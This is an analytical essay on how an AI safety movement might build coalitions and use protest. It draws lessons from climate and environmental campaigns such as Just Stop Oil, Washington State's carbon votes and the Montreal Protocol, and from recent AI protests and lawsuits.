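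AI is further along toward partisanship among politicians and donors. The White House has sided with the industry on state laws, the companies have a large campaign operation, and many people who work on AI policy know which party they would rather deal with. The closest match in environmental politics is probably early 1993, just before the energy tax. Democrats are about to control Congress, and voters dislike data centres and worry about jobs. Democrats will be tempted to write an AI bill with little Republican help, and Trump would probably veto it. Some Republicans have so far been able to criticise the AI companies, but a veto fight would force them to choose between doing that and supporting their president.

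The Republican Party had no organised faction that wanted an energy tax in 1993, but today it has one that wants to restrain AI companies. This faction, the populist right, has already helped to defeat preemption twice in Congress. To keep its support, safety advocates could endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, even if that means weaker bills.

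## Do radical protesters help or hurt moderates?

Keeping the support of both parties is harder once voters associate a cause with people who block roads. But disruptive protesters can also make the rest of their movement look reasonable. Researchers call it the radical flank effect when a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984, after finding that white donors gave more to moderate black civil rights groups as more radical ones emerged.

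### Contrast and association

Radical protesters can help moderates through the contrast effect. For example, a driver delayed by climate protesters may welcome the milder approach of a group that lobbies Parliament. But the protesters can also hurt moderates by association if the driver decides that all climate campaigners are a nuisance.

Which effect wins depends largely on whether people can tell the groups apart:

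**change in support = share who can tell them apart × gain from contrast − share who can't × loss from association**

Suppose contrast adds 4 points of support and association takes away 6. The moderates gain only if more than 60% of the public can distinguish them from the radicals. Moderates can raise that share by publicly disowning the radicals, and their opponents can lower it by insisting that the two groups are the same.

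Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that violent acts can tarnish a whole movement. That sounds right, but the experimental evidence for it is less clear than one might expect.

### Experiments with invented groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,116 people read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks, and included activists who advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used the same design for climate groups, and the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies'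 property and threw stones at employees' cars.

In both experiments, people supported the peaceful group more if they had read about the radicals first. Its average support was 5.25 instead of 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and 73.2 instead of 69.3 out of 100 in the second. Each difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. If you picked one person at random from each half of an experiment, the one who had read about the radicals would be more supportive about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics lowered support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times what the peaceful group gained.

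Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demands. The climate group called for either phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or ending all fossil fuel use within a year. The more extreme demand made the group itself less popular but, unlike extreme tactics, had no significant effect on support for the moderates.

The effect was much the same for Republicans and Democrats. But Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design favoured contrast, because people read about the two groups one after the other. Nobody was trying to convince them that the groups were connected, either. Even stone-throwing helped the moderates under those conditions, but a real act of violence would dominate the news for days, and politicians would demand to know who had encouraged it.

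Other experiments, including some by two of the same researchers, found a backlash. *Activist's dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movement behind them. Both sets of results can be true, because a protest can make its own organisers unpopular while helping another group that had no part in it.

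Two newer studies mostly fit this pattern. In Dasch, Bellm and colleagues' *The Radical Flank*, 485 people in Britain read about a campaign over sustainable university catering, and 455 in the United States read about one against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the catering campaign and lowered support for the radicals in the fracking campaign. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they harmed the wider climate movement.

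### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Real protests are harder to study, but Just Stop Oil gave researchers an opportunity in November 2022. Members of the British group, which wanted to end new oil and gas licences, spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

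Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points of extra support, and awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. So even if the link is entirely causal, most of the rise probably had another cause. The obvious candidate is the UN's COP27 climate conference, which began during the same fortnight.

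The study found no similar gain in support for climate policies among people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil. The trend was slightly negative, but well within the range of chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming a little more hostile to climate policies and sympathisers a little more supportive. Asking people about both groups may itself have created some contrast between them. Because Simpson also worked on the 2022 experiments, the study is not a fully independent confirmation of them.

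Evidence from Germany suggests that such effects fade. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future. So did comments on left-leaning news sites, but comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. Over longer periods, the benefit disappeared. People who comment on news articles are not typical voters, but the split between left and right is a concern for any movement that needs support from both.

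### Attention, opinion and law

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) looks at the group's whole three-year campaign. Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but little of it was about oil licences. The *Guardian* clearly stated the group's demand in 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil in April 2022, but in only two of 34 in June 2023. In a small survey that July, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted.

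Public concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Opinion turned against a ban on new licences in mid-2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues blame the Conservative government's campaign for new licences rather than the protesters, because so few people knew what the protesters were demanding. But the government had used the protesters in that campaign. Its energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", deliberately linking the group to a party that wanted the same policy but had called the group "pathetic".

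Labour won the 2024 election and kept its promise to stop issuing new oil and gas licences. In March 2025, Just Stop Oil declared victory and ended its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without the group. The clearest legal change linked to Just Stop Oil was tougher laws against protest, which the Conservatives justified by citing its tactics. In July 2024, a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison.

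Insulate Britain shows how hard it is to trace a policy to a protest. In the autumn of 2021 its members blocked motorways to demand that the government insulate all of Britain's homes by 2030. A few months later the group announced that it had failed. Then Labour put home insulation in its platform, and in November 2022 the government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* calls this proof that disruptive protest works, but the fund pays for such protests, and its main evidence is that the scheme came after them. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime and heating bills had soared, which would have made insulation attractive to any government.

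The protests probably did draw attention to insulation. Davis (2022), a psychologist who also worked on the Just Stop Oil study, argues that people may "shoot the messenger" and still hear the message. Social Change Lab goes further and credits the protests with helping moderate groups win real policy changes. But £1 billion is only about £35 for each home in Britain, and a critic quoted by Big Issue called the scheme "all padding and no substance". The Earthbound Report (2022) argues that the method failed because blocking motorists had nothing to do with insulation, although its writer supported the group's demands and had a friend in prison for them. Protesters who block an AI lab's front door are at least targeting the company they object to.

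### Protests against the AI labs

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI models, makes a radical demand but forbids its members to do anything illegal. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, extreme demands without extreme tactics hardly changed how people saw the moderates. These results give little support to some advocates' hope that demanding a pause will make smaller measures look moderate, but they also suggest that the demand should not do the moderates much harm.

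Stop AI is closer to Just Stop Oil. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and accepted arrest. In 2025 a few other activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because an earlier PauseAI protest had seemed too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that pressuring a company means coming every day and "actually being annoying".

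In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The following March, a rally called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The protesters made a fairly mild demand, that AI companies' chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did too.

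Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto listing the home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally.

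An opponent could easily use those 34 messages to connect an attempted arson with everyone who wants AI regulated. Moderates would struggle to reply because the camp is small and its members know one another. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, and Nate Soares both spoke at the March rally. The Center for AI Safety had earlier made a clear attempt to keep moderates and radicals distinct. It parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

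Many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack, often under their real names, while people in AI safety were appalled. Online comments are weak evidence of what most voters thought, but they suggest that hostility to AI executives extends well beyond people who worry about extinction.

None of the studies above tested a protest about AI. Most British people already had an opinion of Friends of the Earth when Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries, but few voters anywhere could name a moderate AI safety group. The contrast with radicals probably helps moderates less when people don't know who the moderates are. Surveying people before and after a planned protest outside an AI lab would be a good way to test this.

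### The case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that advocates should not try to build a mass movement, because nobody yet knows which policies will work. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold of 10^25 computing operations, would now be defending something unworkable. A small group of experts can change its demands when the technology changes, but supporters of a mass movement tend to see that as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but there is no such count for the risk of human extinction.

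Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement. The arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so organisers would recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or big companies, and those people would reasonably want the movement to work on their concerns. His third objection is that donor funding could make the movement look inauthentic. He thinks senators voted 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws partly because public opposition to the measure threatening those laws looked spontaneous. If safety donors had paid to organise that opposition, the measure's supporters could have dismissed the calls to senators' offices as manufactured.

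Finally, Leicht worries that radicals will taint moderates. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he thinks the public is very unlikely to see them that way when both depend on the same funders. The events of 2026 support him on this point more than on any other.

Leicht's argument about changing demands is weaker. The demand to "slow down until it is safe" has lasted through every change in the technology since 2023, although its details have changed, and in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI workers asked for the means to do roughly that. His alternative, narrow groups that represent, say, young people or artists, also has a problem. He likes that the public would not see them as mainly safety groups, but if a reporter found that AI safety funders were backing one, the charge of fakery would damage it more than it would damage a movement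 that had been open about its aims.

### The case for one

In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab lists five things that successful movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money, and a political opening. It described AI's opponents as scattered and most people as more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Grievances and political openings are much easier to find now, after an election in which candidates campaigned against data centres.

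The main precedents are Greta Thunberg's school strike, which grew from one teenager in 2018 into a worldwide movement, and Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests in London, after which Parliament declared a climate emergency. They show that a movement can grow very quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it can change the law, since Parliament's declaration didn't oblige anyone to cut emissions.

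A better argument for a movement is that insiders have struggled to keep what they won. A policy that only a few experts understand has few defenders when the government changes. Safety advocates working within government helped shape Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the British institute that tests new models, and the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. Donald Trump revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the transparency rules.

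Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that groups backed by organised voters will shape the result. In a poll the article cites, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI, so its advocates may need to join other causes to get it discussed at all. But Leicht concludes from similar evidence that the other causes would push it out.

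The article also argues that a larger movement might prevent violence by giving angry people something useful to do. Decades of climate activism, much of it warning of the end of civilisation, have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. The attack on Altman's house came while the movement was still tiny, so a mass movement can't have caused it. But a movement more open to the public would have less control over who joins, and opponents would hold it responsible for the actions of more people.

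Advocates do not all have to choose the same approach. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined public pressure with allies in Parliament. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, 20 years after the campaign's main committee was founded, and slavery lasted for decades more in the colonies. That timeline would discourage someone who expects superintelligence within five years.

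### Would a movement drive away the experts?

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, raised a different concern during a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He described two futures for AI safety, which he admitted were caricatures. In one, it becomes the place where the best young machine learning researchers go to talk about how models work, so governments can find competent people when the public demands regulation. In the other, it comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people, but it repels the researchers who know most about the technology and produces symbolic laws full of loopholes. He said someone had already called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

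Ngo also feared that activists would come to oppose useful safety research, as many environmentalists opposed nuclear power. Someone who believes the labs can't be reformed may see any progress on alignment as good publicity for them. Ngo asked people to consider how campaigning for a pause affects a community's culture, but he didn't ask them to stop.

One reply was that the comparison could equally support activism, because environmentalists built broad coalitions and helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo answered that money speeds up solar power more than alignment research, where progress is harder to measure. This difference matters less to campaigners who mainly want more time for that research.

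So far, protest has not turned most worried researchers against slowing down. In 2026, after three years of demonstrations outside the labs, people who worked there issued a statement asking for the means to pace AI. The protests may not have contributed to this, since the models' rapid progress was frightening enough. Researchers who want a slowdown may also still avoid the protesters. Ngo has criticised the quiet approach too. In a survey of safety experts about two years before the March rally, he said the community had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals, and that outsiders could not easily tell this apart from a grab for power.

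## Can campaigns over present and future harms work together?

A movement that needs more supporters can look among people with other complaints about the same companies. For AI safety advocates, those people include the AI ethics camp and the neighbours of new data centres. American environmentalists faced a similar choice in 1990, when activists from minority communities told them they were neglecting the places where those communities lived.

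### The letter to the ten largest green groups

The environmental justice movement opposes burdening poor and minority communities with pollution and its harms. In March 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project, an Albuquerque group in the movement, wrote to the ten largest American environmental groups. According to High Country News, the project's director, Richard Moore, had asked Earth Day's organisers to include contaminated groundwater, uranium mining and the smell from sewage plants, and they had told him these issues weren't relevant.

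In the letter, which about a hundred people signed, the Southwest Organizing Project (1990) accused the green groups of claiming to represent people they never consulted. For example, it said the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a law that put 13,000 acres of the Acoma people's ancestral land into a national monument, and that other groups were opposing a Chicano sheep-grazing project in one of the poorest parts of the country. The signatories also objected that the groups took money from companies such as Exxon and Dow Chemical, and that their campaigns closed workplaces without regard for the workers.

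They wanted the groups to leave communities of colour within 60 days and stay out until people from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff. Taylor's *Race, Diversity, and Transparency in Environmental Organizations* cites an informal survey that put the share at about 1.9% in 1990. Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund admitted that green groups had "done a miserable job of reaching out to minorities", but suggested that minorities were more interested in poverty and discrimination than in the environment.

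Michael Fischer, who ran the Sierra Club, resented the letter at first and then used it to pressure his board. He had been trying to persuade the board to fund communities fighting toxic dumps and uranium mines. One member had complained that he was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization".

In October 1991, about 1,100 people attended the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington, D.C. The United Church of Christ, which sponsored the event, credits them in *30th Anniversary* with redefining "environment" to mean more than remote wilderness. Fischer and the head of the Natural Resources Defense Council sat on stage through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to reply.

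The green groups mostly thought the activists were complaining about hiring. High Country News' *Letter of intent*, a response from the environmental justice side, says the activists wanted environmentalists to join a broader struggle for economic and social justice, and had never simply wanted to join the existing movement and its agenda.

Hiring also changed the most. People of colour made up about 16% of staff at the 324 organisations that Taylor studied in 2015. A later survey of 67 groups put the figure at 29.8%, according to Giving Compass, though groups that volunteer such data probably do better than the rest. Funding changed less. The Climate Justice Alliance, which represents grassroots groups and wants more funding for them, reports that they get only 3% of the climate funding from 50 influential American foundations. Around 2010 the Sierra Club's environmental justice programme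 had 12 organisers and a budget of about $1 million, and its director said no other big environmental group had a comparable staff.

Supporting a community is also difficult when its members disagree. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the Sierra Club from its land for helping to close a power station that bought the tribe's coal, but many leaders of the local campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo.

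The Sierra Club later became an example for people who think a broad agenda is dangerous. It has lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, and has laid off staff three times since 2022. The *New York Times* report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* blames the club's move from climate change to a wider set of causes, and the infighting that followed. Both probably did hurt the club, but the 2019 count dates from Donald Trump's first term, when opposition to him brought green groups many new supporters, some of whom would have left whatever the club did.

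### Washington State's carbon votes

Climate campaigners in Washington State wrote one carbon tax without the justice groups, then another with them. The first, Initiative 732, went to voters in November 2016. It would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a tonne, rising to $25 after a year and more slowly after that, and used the revenue to cut other taxes.

The state's *Fiscal Impact Statement for Initiative 732* estimates that the carbon tax would have raised $2.19 billion in the 2021 fiscal year. The plan would have given back more than that: $1.72 billion to shoppers through a lower sales tax, $473 million to manufacturers, and $296 million in rebates to low-paid workers. Over its first four years it would have cost the state a net $797 million, roughly a tenth of the carbon revenue. The campaign said the state had miscalculated. Carbon Washington (2016), which ran the campaign, also advertised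 rebates of up to $1,500 a year for 460,000 low-income households. The state's figures imply an average rebate of about $550.

Justice groups complained that nobody had consulted them and that the plan invested nothing in the most polluted places. Rich Stolz of OneAmerica, an immigrant rights group, told Fortune (2016) that the plan was "not a path that makes sense for our communities". His coalition had been preparing its own measure, and last-minute talks about combining the two had failed the year before. A PBS column, *Washington's carbon tax doesn't address environmental justice*, argued that a measure that ignored fairness would make the long-term goals harder to reach. The Sightline Institute lists the Washington Environmental Council among the groups that refused to support the tax. The Northwest Progressive Institute (2016) reported that the state's labour council and Democratic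 Party opposed it outright. Voters rejected the tax by 59% to 41%.

Two years later, environmental groups, unions and racial justice advocates campaigned together for Initiative 1631, with support from tribal leaders. The Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Initiative 1631* (2018) describes a fee of $15 a tonne from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation. This time the state would spend the money instead of returning it, with 70% going to clean air and energy, 25% to water and forests, and 5% to helping communities prepare for climate change. At least 35% of the spending had to benefit tribal lands or heavily polluted areas, and at least 10% had to go to projects that a tribe had formally endorsed. The initiative also included a $50 million fund for fossil fuel workers.

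Opponents of Washington's 2018 carbon fee measure, Initiative 1631, raised $31.5 million, twice as much as its supporters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Voters reject carbon fee in I-1631*. Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)* puts BP America's contribution at $13.15 million. The opponents' advertisements warned about petrol prices and pointed out that some of the state's polluting industries would be exempt. The measure lost by 56.57% to 43.43%, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Senior Fellow Dave Archambault II Headlines Climate Action Rally* (2018).

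The fee, the electorate and the opposition's budget also changed between the two votes, so the second was a less clean test of two rival theories of climate politics than Vox (2018) had claimed beforehand. Still, a nearly united left did less than three points better than a divided one had in 2016. The 2016 quarrel probably did not decide that year's result, since the tax lost by 18 points.

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the results precinct by precinct. Ideology, measured by how people voted on other initiatives, explained 90% of the differences between precincts, but it doesn't explain why support was low overall. For the average voter's opposition, they point partly to the expected rise in energy bills. They also found that conservatives preferred the 2016 version and liberals the 2018 one, so writing the justice groups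 into the measure won votes on the left and lost some on the right. An earlier version of the study (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) estimated that the two campaigns had reduced support by 20 percentage points, far more than either design gained.

In 2021 Washington State's Democratic legislature passed a carbon price without asking voters. The Climate Commitment Act sets a falling cap on emissions and makes large polluters buy permits, mostly at auction. Conservatives put a repeal on the ballot in 2024, and about 62% of voters rejected it.

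| Measure | Who would pay | Who would get the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 tax | Users of fossil fuels | Shoppers, manufacturers and low-paid workers | Lost, 41% to 59% |
| 2018 fee | Fuel and power companies, with exemptions for ships, aircraft and some heavy industry | Clean energy, water and forests, with at least 35% benefiting polluted or tribal areas | Lost, 43% to 57% |
| 2021 cap | Large polluters, with free permits for some heavy industry | Clean energy, transport and climate projects, with at least 35% for overburdened communities and 10% for tribal projects | Passed, and survived a repeal vote |

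The cap passed with a different set of supporters from the 2018 fee. BP, the fee's biggest opponent, supported the cap. Front and Centered, a coalition led by communities of colour, opposed it because a refinery can buy permits and keep polluting the neighbourhood around it. The law allowed permit trading anyway, but it adopted the spending rules that justice groups had helped write for the 2018 measure, so they got much of what they wanted on how the money would be spent.

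The 2024 vote is the hardest to interpret. Voters who had twice refused to start a carbon price voted to keep one when its auctions were already paying for buses and other projects. Repeal would have taken benefits away from people, including some who lived far from the neighbourhoods that the 35% rule protects. Washington is also unusually favourable to carbon pricing. Anderson and colleagues forecast that no other state was liberal enough to pass either of the first two measures.

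### The pause letter and the ethics camp's reply

The AI camps had their own quarrel in March 2023, over a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Within days Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues published a reply. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, but they thought the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and ignored companies' existing practices, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

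The two sides asked for some of the same things. The pause letter also called for watermarks on AI-generated content and liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose when content was synthetic and to document how they trained their systems.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the accusations the AI ethics and safety camps make against each other. Members of the ethics camp say that safety advocates believe the industry's hype and give odds of catastrophe without evidence. They describe the safety camp as a small, wealthy and mostly white group that worries about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach people like them. Some trace the safety camp's ideas to eugenics. Members of the ethics camp also complain that talk of extinction takes money and political attention from people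 AI is harming now, and that it helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful.

Safety advocates reply that the ethics camp dismisses the danger with insults instead of arguments. They say that people who call language models "spicy autocorrect" have not considered what later versions could do. If the danger is real, they argue, concentrating on biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

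Bristow and colleagues think the main factual disagreement is whether anyone will soon be able to build AI that people cannot control. Most of the safety camp expects this eventually, while the ethics camp considers it very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Someone who changed their mind about that would have to reconsider much of the rest, including how urgent the problem is and whether the other side is sincere. The camps also have different values. Safety advocates mostly try to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worse off.

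But Bristow and colleagues say the division into two opposing camps is false. Neither camp trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and both blame competition for much of the danger, support many of the same rules, and fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to reverse. Many people hold a mix of views that fits neither stereotype, and other groups, such as open-source developers and security professionals, have different concerns. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) adds a third faction, motivated by profit and national security. The essay agrees with the ethics camp about which dangers to address first, but argues that society can deal with more than one problem at a time.

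This is a useful correction, though the shared aims are fairly general. Nearly everyone in Washington State's climate movement wanted a price on carbon, but they still fought in 2016 over how to spend the revenue. Two AI camps can likewise both want regulation but disagree about what inspectors should check.

### What safety research leaves out

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro), a critique from the ethics side, tries to measure that disagreement. It used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, and in 2025 it overtook ethics research for the first time, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. In their abstracts, 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named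 Black communities.

Some of this follows from Silva's definitions. Silva counted discrimination as an ethics topic unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of advanced AI, and did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore be among the 89% that mention no such harm. Silva knew the definitions would have this effect and checked the papers' wording separately. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety.

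That finding is more persuasive, partly because some of those papers were about safety measures themselves. Several found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. Safety researchers should want to know that a company that installs such a filter to make its chatbot safer can silence some of its users.

The figures give less support to the complaint that safety crowds out ethics, since the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period and their share of the total stayed between 5% and 7%. But conference papers are a poor guide to political attention, where the ethics camp has a better case. Silva points out that frontier labs' safety policies mostly require action when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or could escape control, and that few have any threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies are exceptions.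 A model can pass every test for catastrophe and still treat some people unfairly. This resembles Front and Centered's objection to Washington's cap, that a state can meet its emissions target while one neighbourhood still breathes dirty air.

The safety camp could make a similar complaint about the same papers. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, were about controlling AI systems, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Much of this work appears outside academic conferences, so the count understates how much of it exists. But the growth in "safety" papers has not been mainly on the topics that campaigners for a pause talk about.

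### Data centres and a lawsuit

By late 2026, public anger at AI had given the two camps some common opponents. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided local data centre measures, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). In December 2025, over 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, had called on Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres.

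*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The safety camp has different reasons for opposing data centers. A company can fix most of the residents' complaints by building its own solar farm, recycling its cooling water and paying the town generously, which would satisfy many of them. Safety advocates would gain nothing, because the data center would still train the same models. If a town rejects a project, the company may also just build it in another town.

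A national moratorium, by contrast, would slow the growth of computing power across the country. Safety advocates and environmentalists could both support it, at least until cleaner electricity satisfied the environmentalists.

The lawsuit that followed is better evidence that the two kinds of campaign are combining. On 12 November several nonprofits, including the consumer rights group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

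In 2023 many critics dismissed those warnings as advertising. Three years later Public Citizen, a group from outside the safety camp, is quoting them to a judge and asking for more than the pause letter did. This weakens the complaint that talk of extinction only helps the companies. It doesn't prove that Public Citizen now expects human extinction, because a defendant's own warning is useful to a lawyer whether or not the lawyer believes it.

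So these groups do work together against particular companies and projects. Rumman Chowdhury, for example, signed the November statement against Anthropic alongside people who want AI stopped altogether. The groups have found it much harder to write a law together than to agree on an opponent, and Washington's campaigners had the same trouble.

### One cause or several

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues against this kind of breadth. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and who posts constantly about housing policy between television appearances. Even if she is right about housing, people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay separates the politics the cause needs, such as licences and treaties, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. It recommends that safety organisations take no position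 on other subjects, that prominent advocates keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement look for champions in both parties.

One reader replied that keeping its distance from the left had already hurt the movement. The reader argued that people with left-wing instincts would have distrusted the profit motive and opposed the AI companies from outside instead of joining them to work on alignment. The essay's writer answered that many people on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, which contradicts the safety camp's basic premise. That was a fair objection for a long time, but AI's results in 2026 have made it much harder to believe that AI doesn't work, so one obstacle to an alliance is shrinking.

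The asteroid example is a persuasive argument for leaving housing and foreign policy out of an AI campaign, but a weaker one for leaving out biased algorithms, which are also a problem with AI. A group that already agrees on its priorities can easily mistake them for the whole subject. The Sierra Club director who complained about social welfare in 1990 was also arguing for a single cause, even though the issues in question were toxic dumps and uranium mines, which are environmental problems.

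A movement can still lose supporters by broadening its campaign, depending on which cause it adds. In Washington, the 2018 design appealed more to liberals and less to conservatives. Safety advocates currently have allies on the populist right who care about jobs and children and would probably dislike a campaign built around racial justice. The advocates might lose little support by adding protection for workers. They could lose Republicans whose votes they need if they adopt the ethics camp's whole programme, but they could also lose Democrats if they keep quiet about discrimination.

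They can avoid some of this by agreeing on bills without merging their movements. A law that requires independent testing could cover both dangerous capabilities and discrimination, and Bristow and colleagues suggest giving such concerns to separate teams within one institution. Protecting employees who report wrongdoing would also help both camps. The ethics camp would have reason to insist on a guaranteed minimum share of the regulator's budget, as Washington's justice groups did with their 35%, because a regulator with limited funds could otherwise spend them all on catastrophic risks. Safety advocates would need to offer that share before they finish drafting a bill. The sponsors of Washington's 2016 tax didn't negotiate with the justice coalition until the last minute, when each side already had its own plan.

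## Which coalitions won laws, and which lost them?

When two camps agree on a bill, they still have to get it past the companies it would regulate, which usually have more money and better lobbyists. Environmentalists have sometimes recruited a few of those companies. This helped them protect the ozone layer and reduce acid rain, but it failed on climate change in 2010.

### The Montreal Protocol

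In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, disputed this for years. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost much more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless the law required it.

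DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. The evidence had become more alarming the year before, when British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The company also had commercial reasons, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it was well placed to sell the replacements. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them but not their European rivals, so they preferred a treaty.

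The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Only a few companies made the chemicals, so production was easy to count. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers. Poor countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

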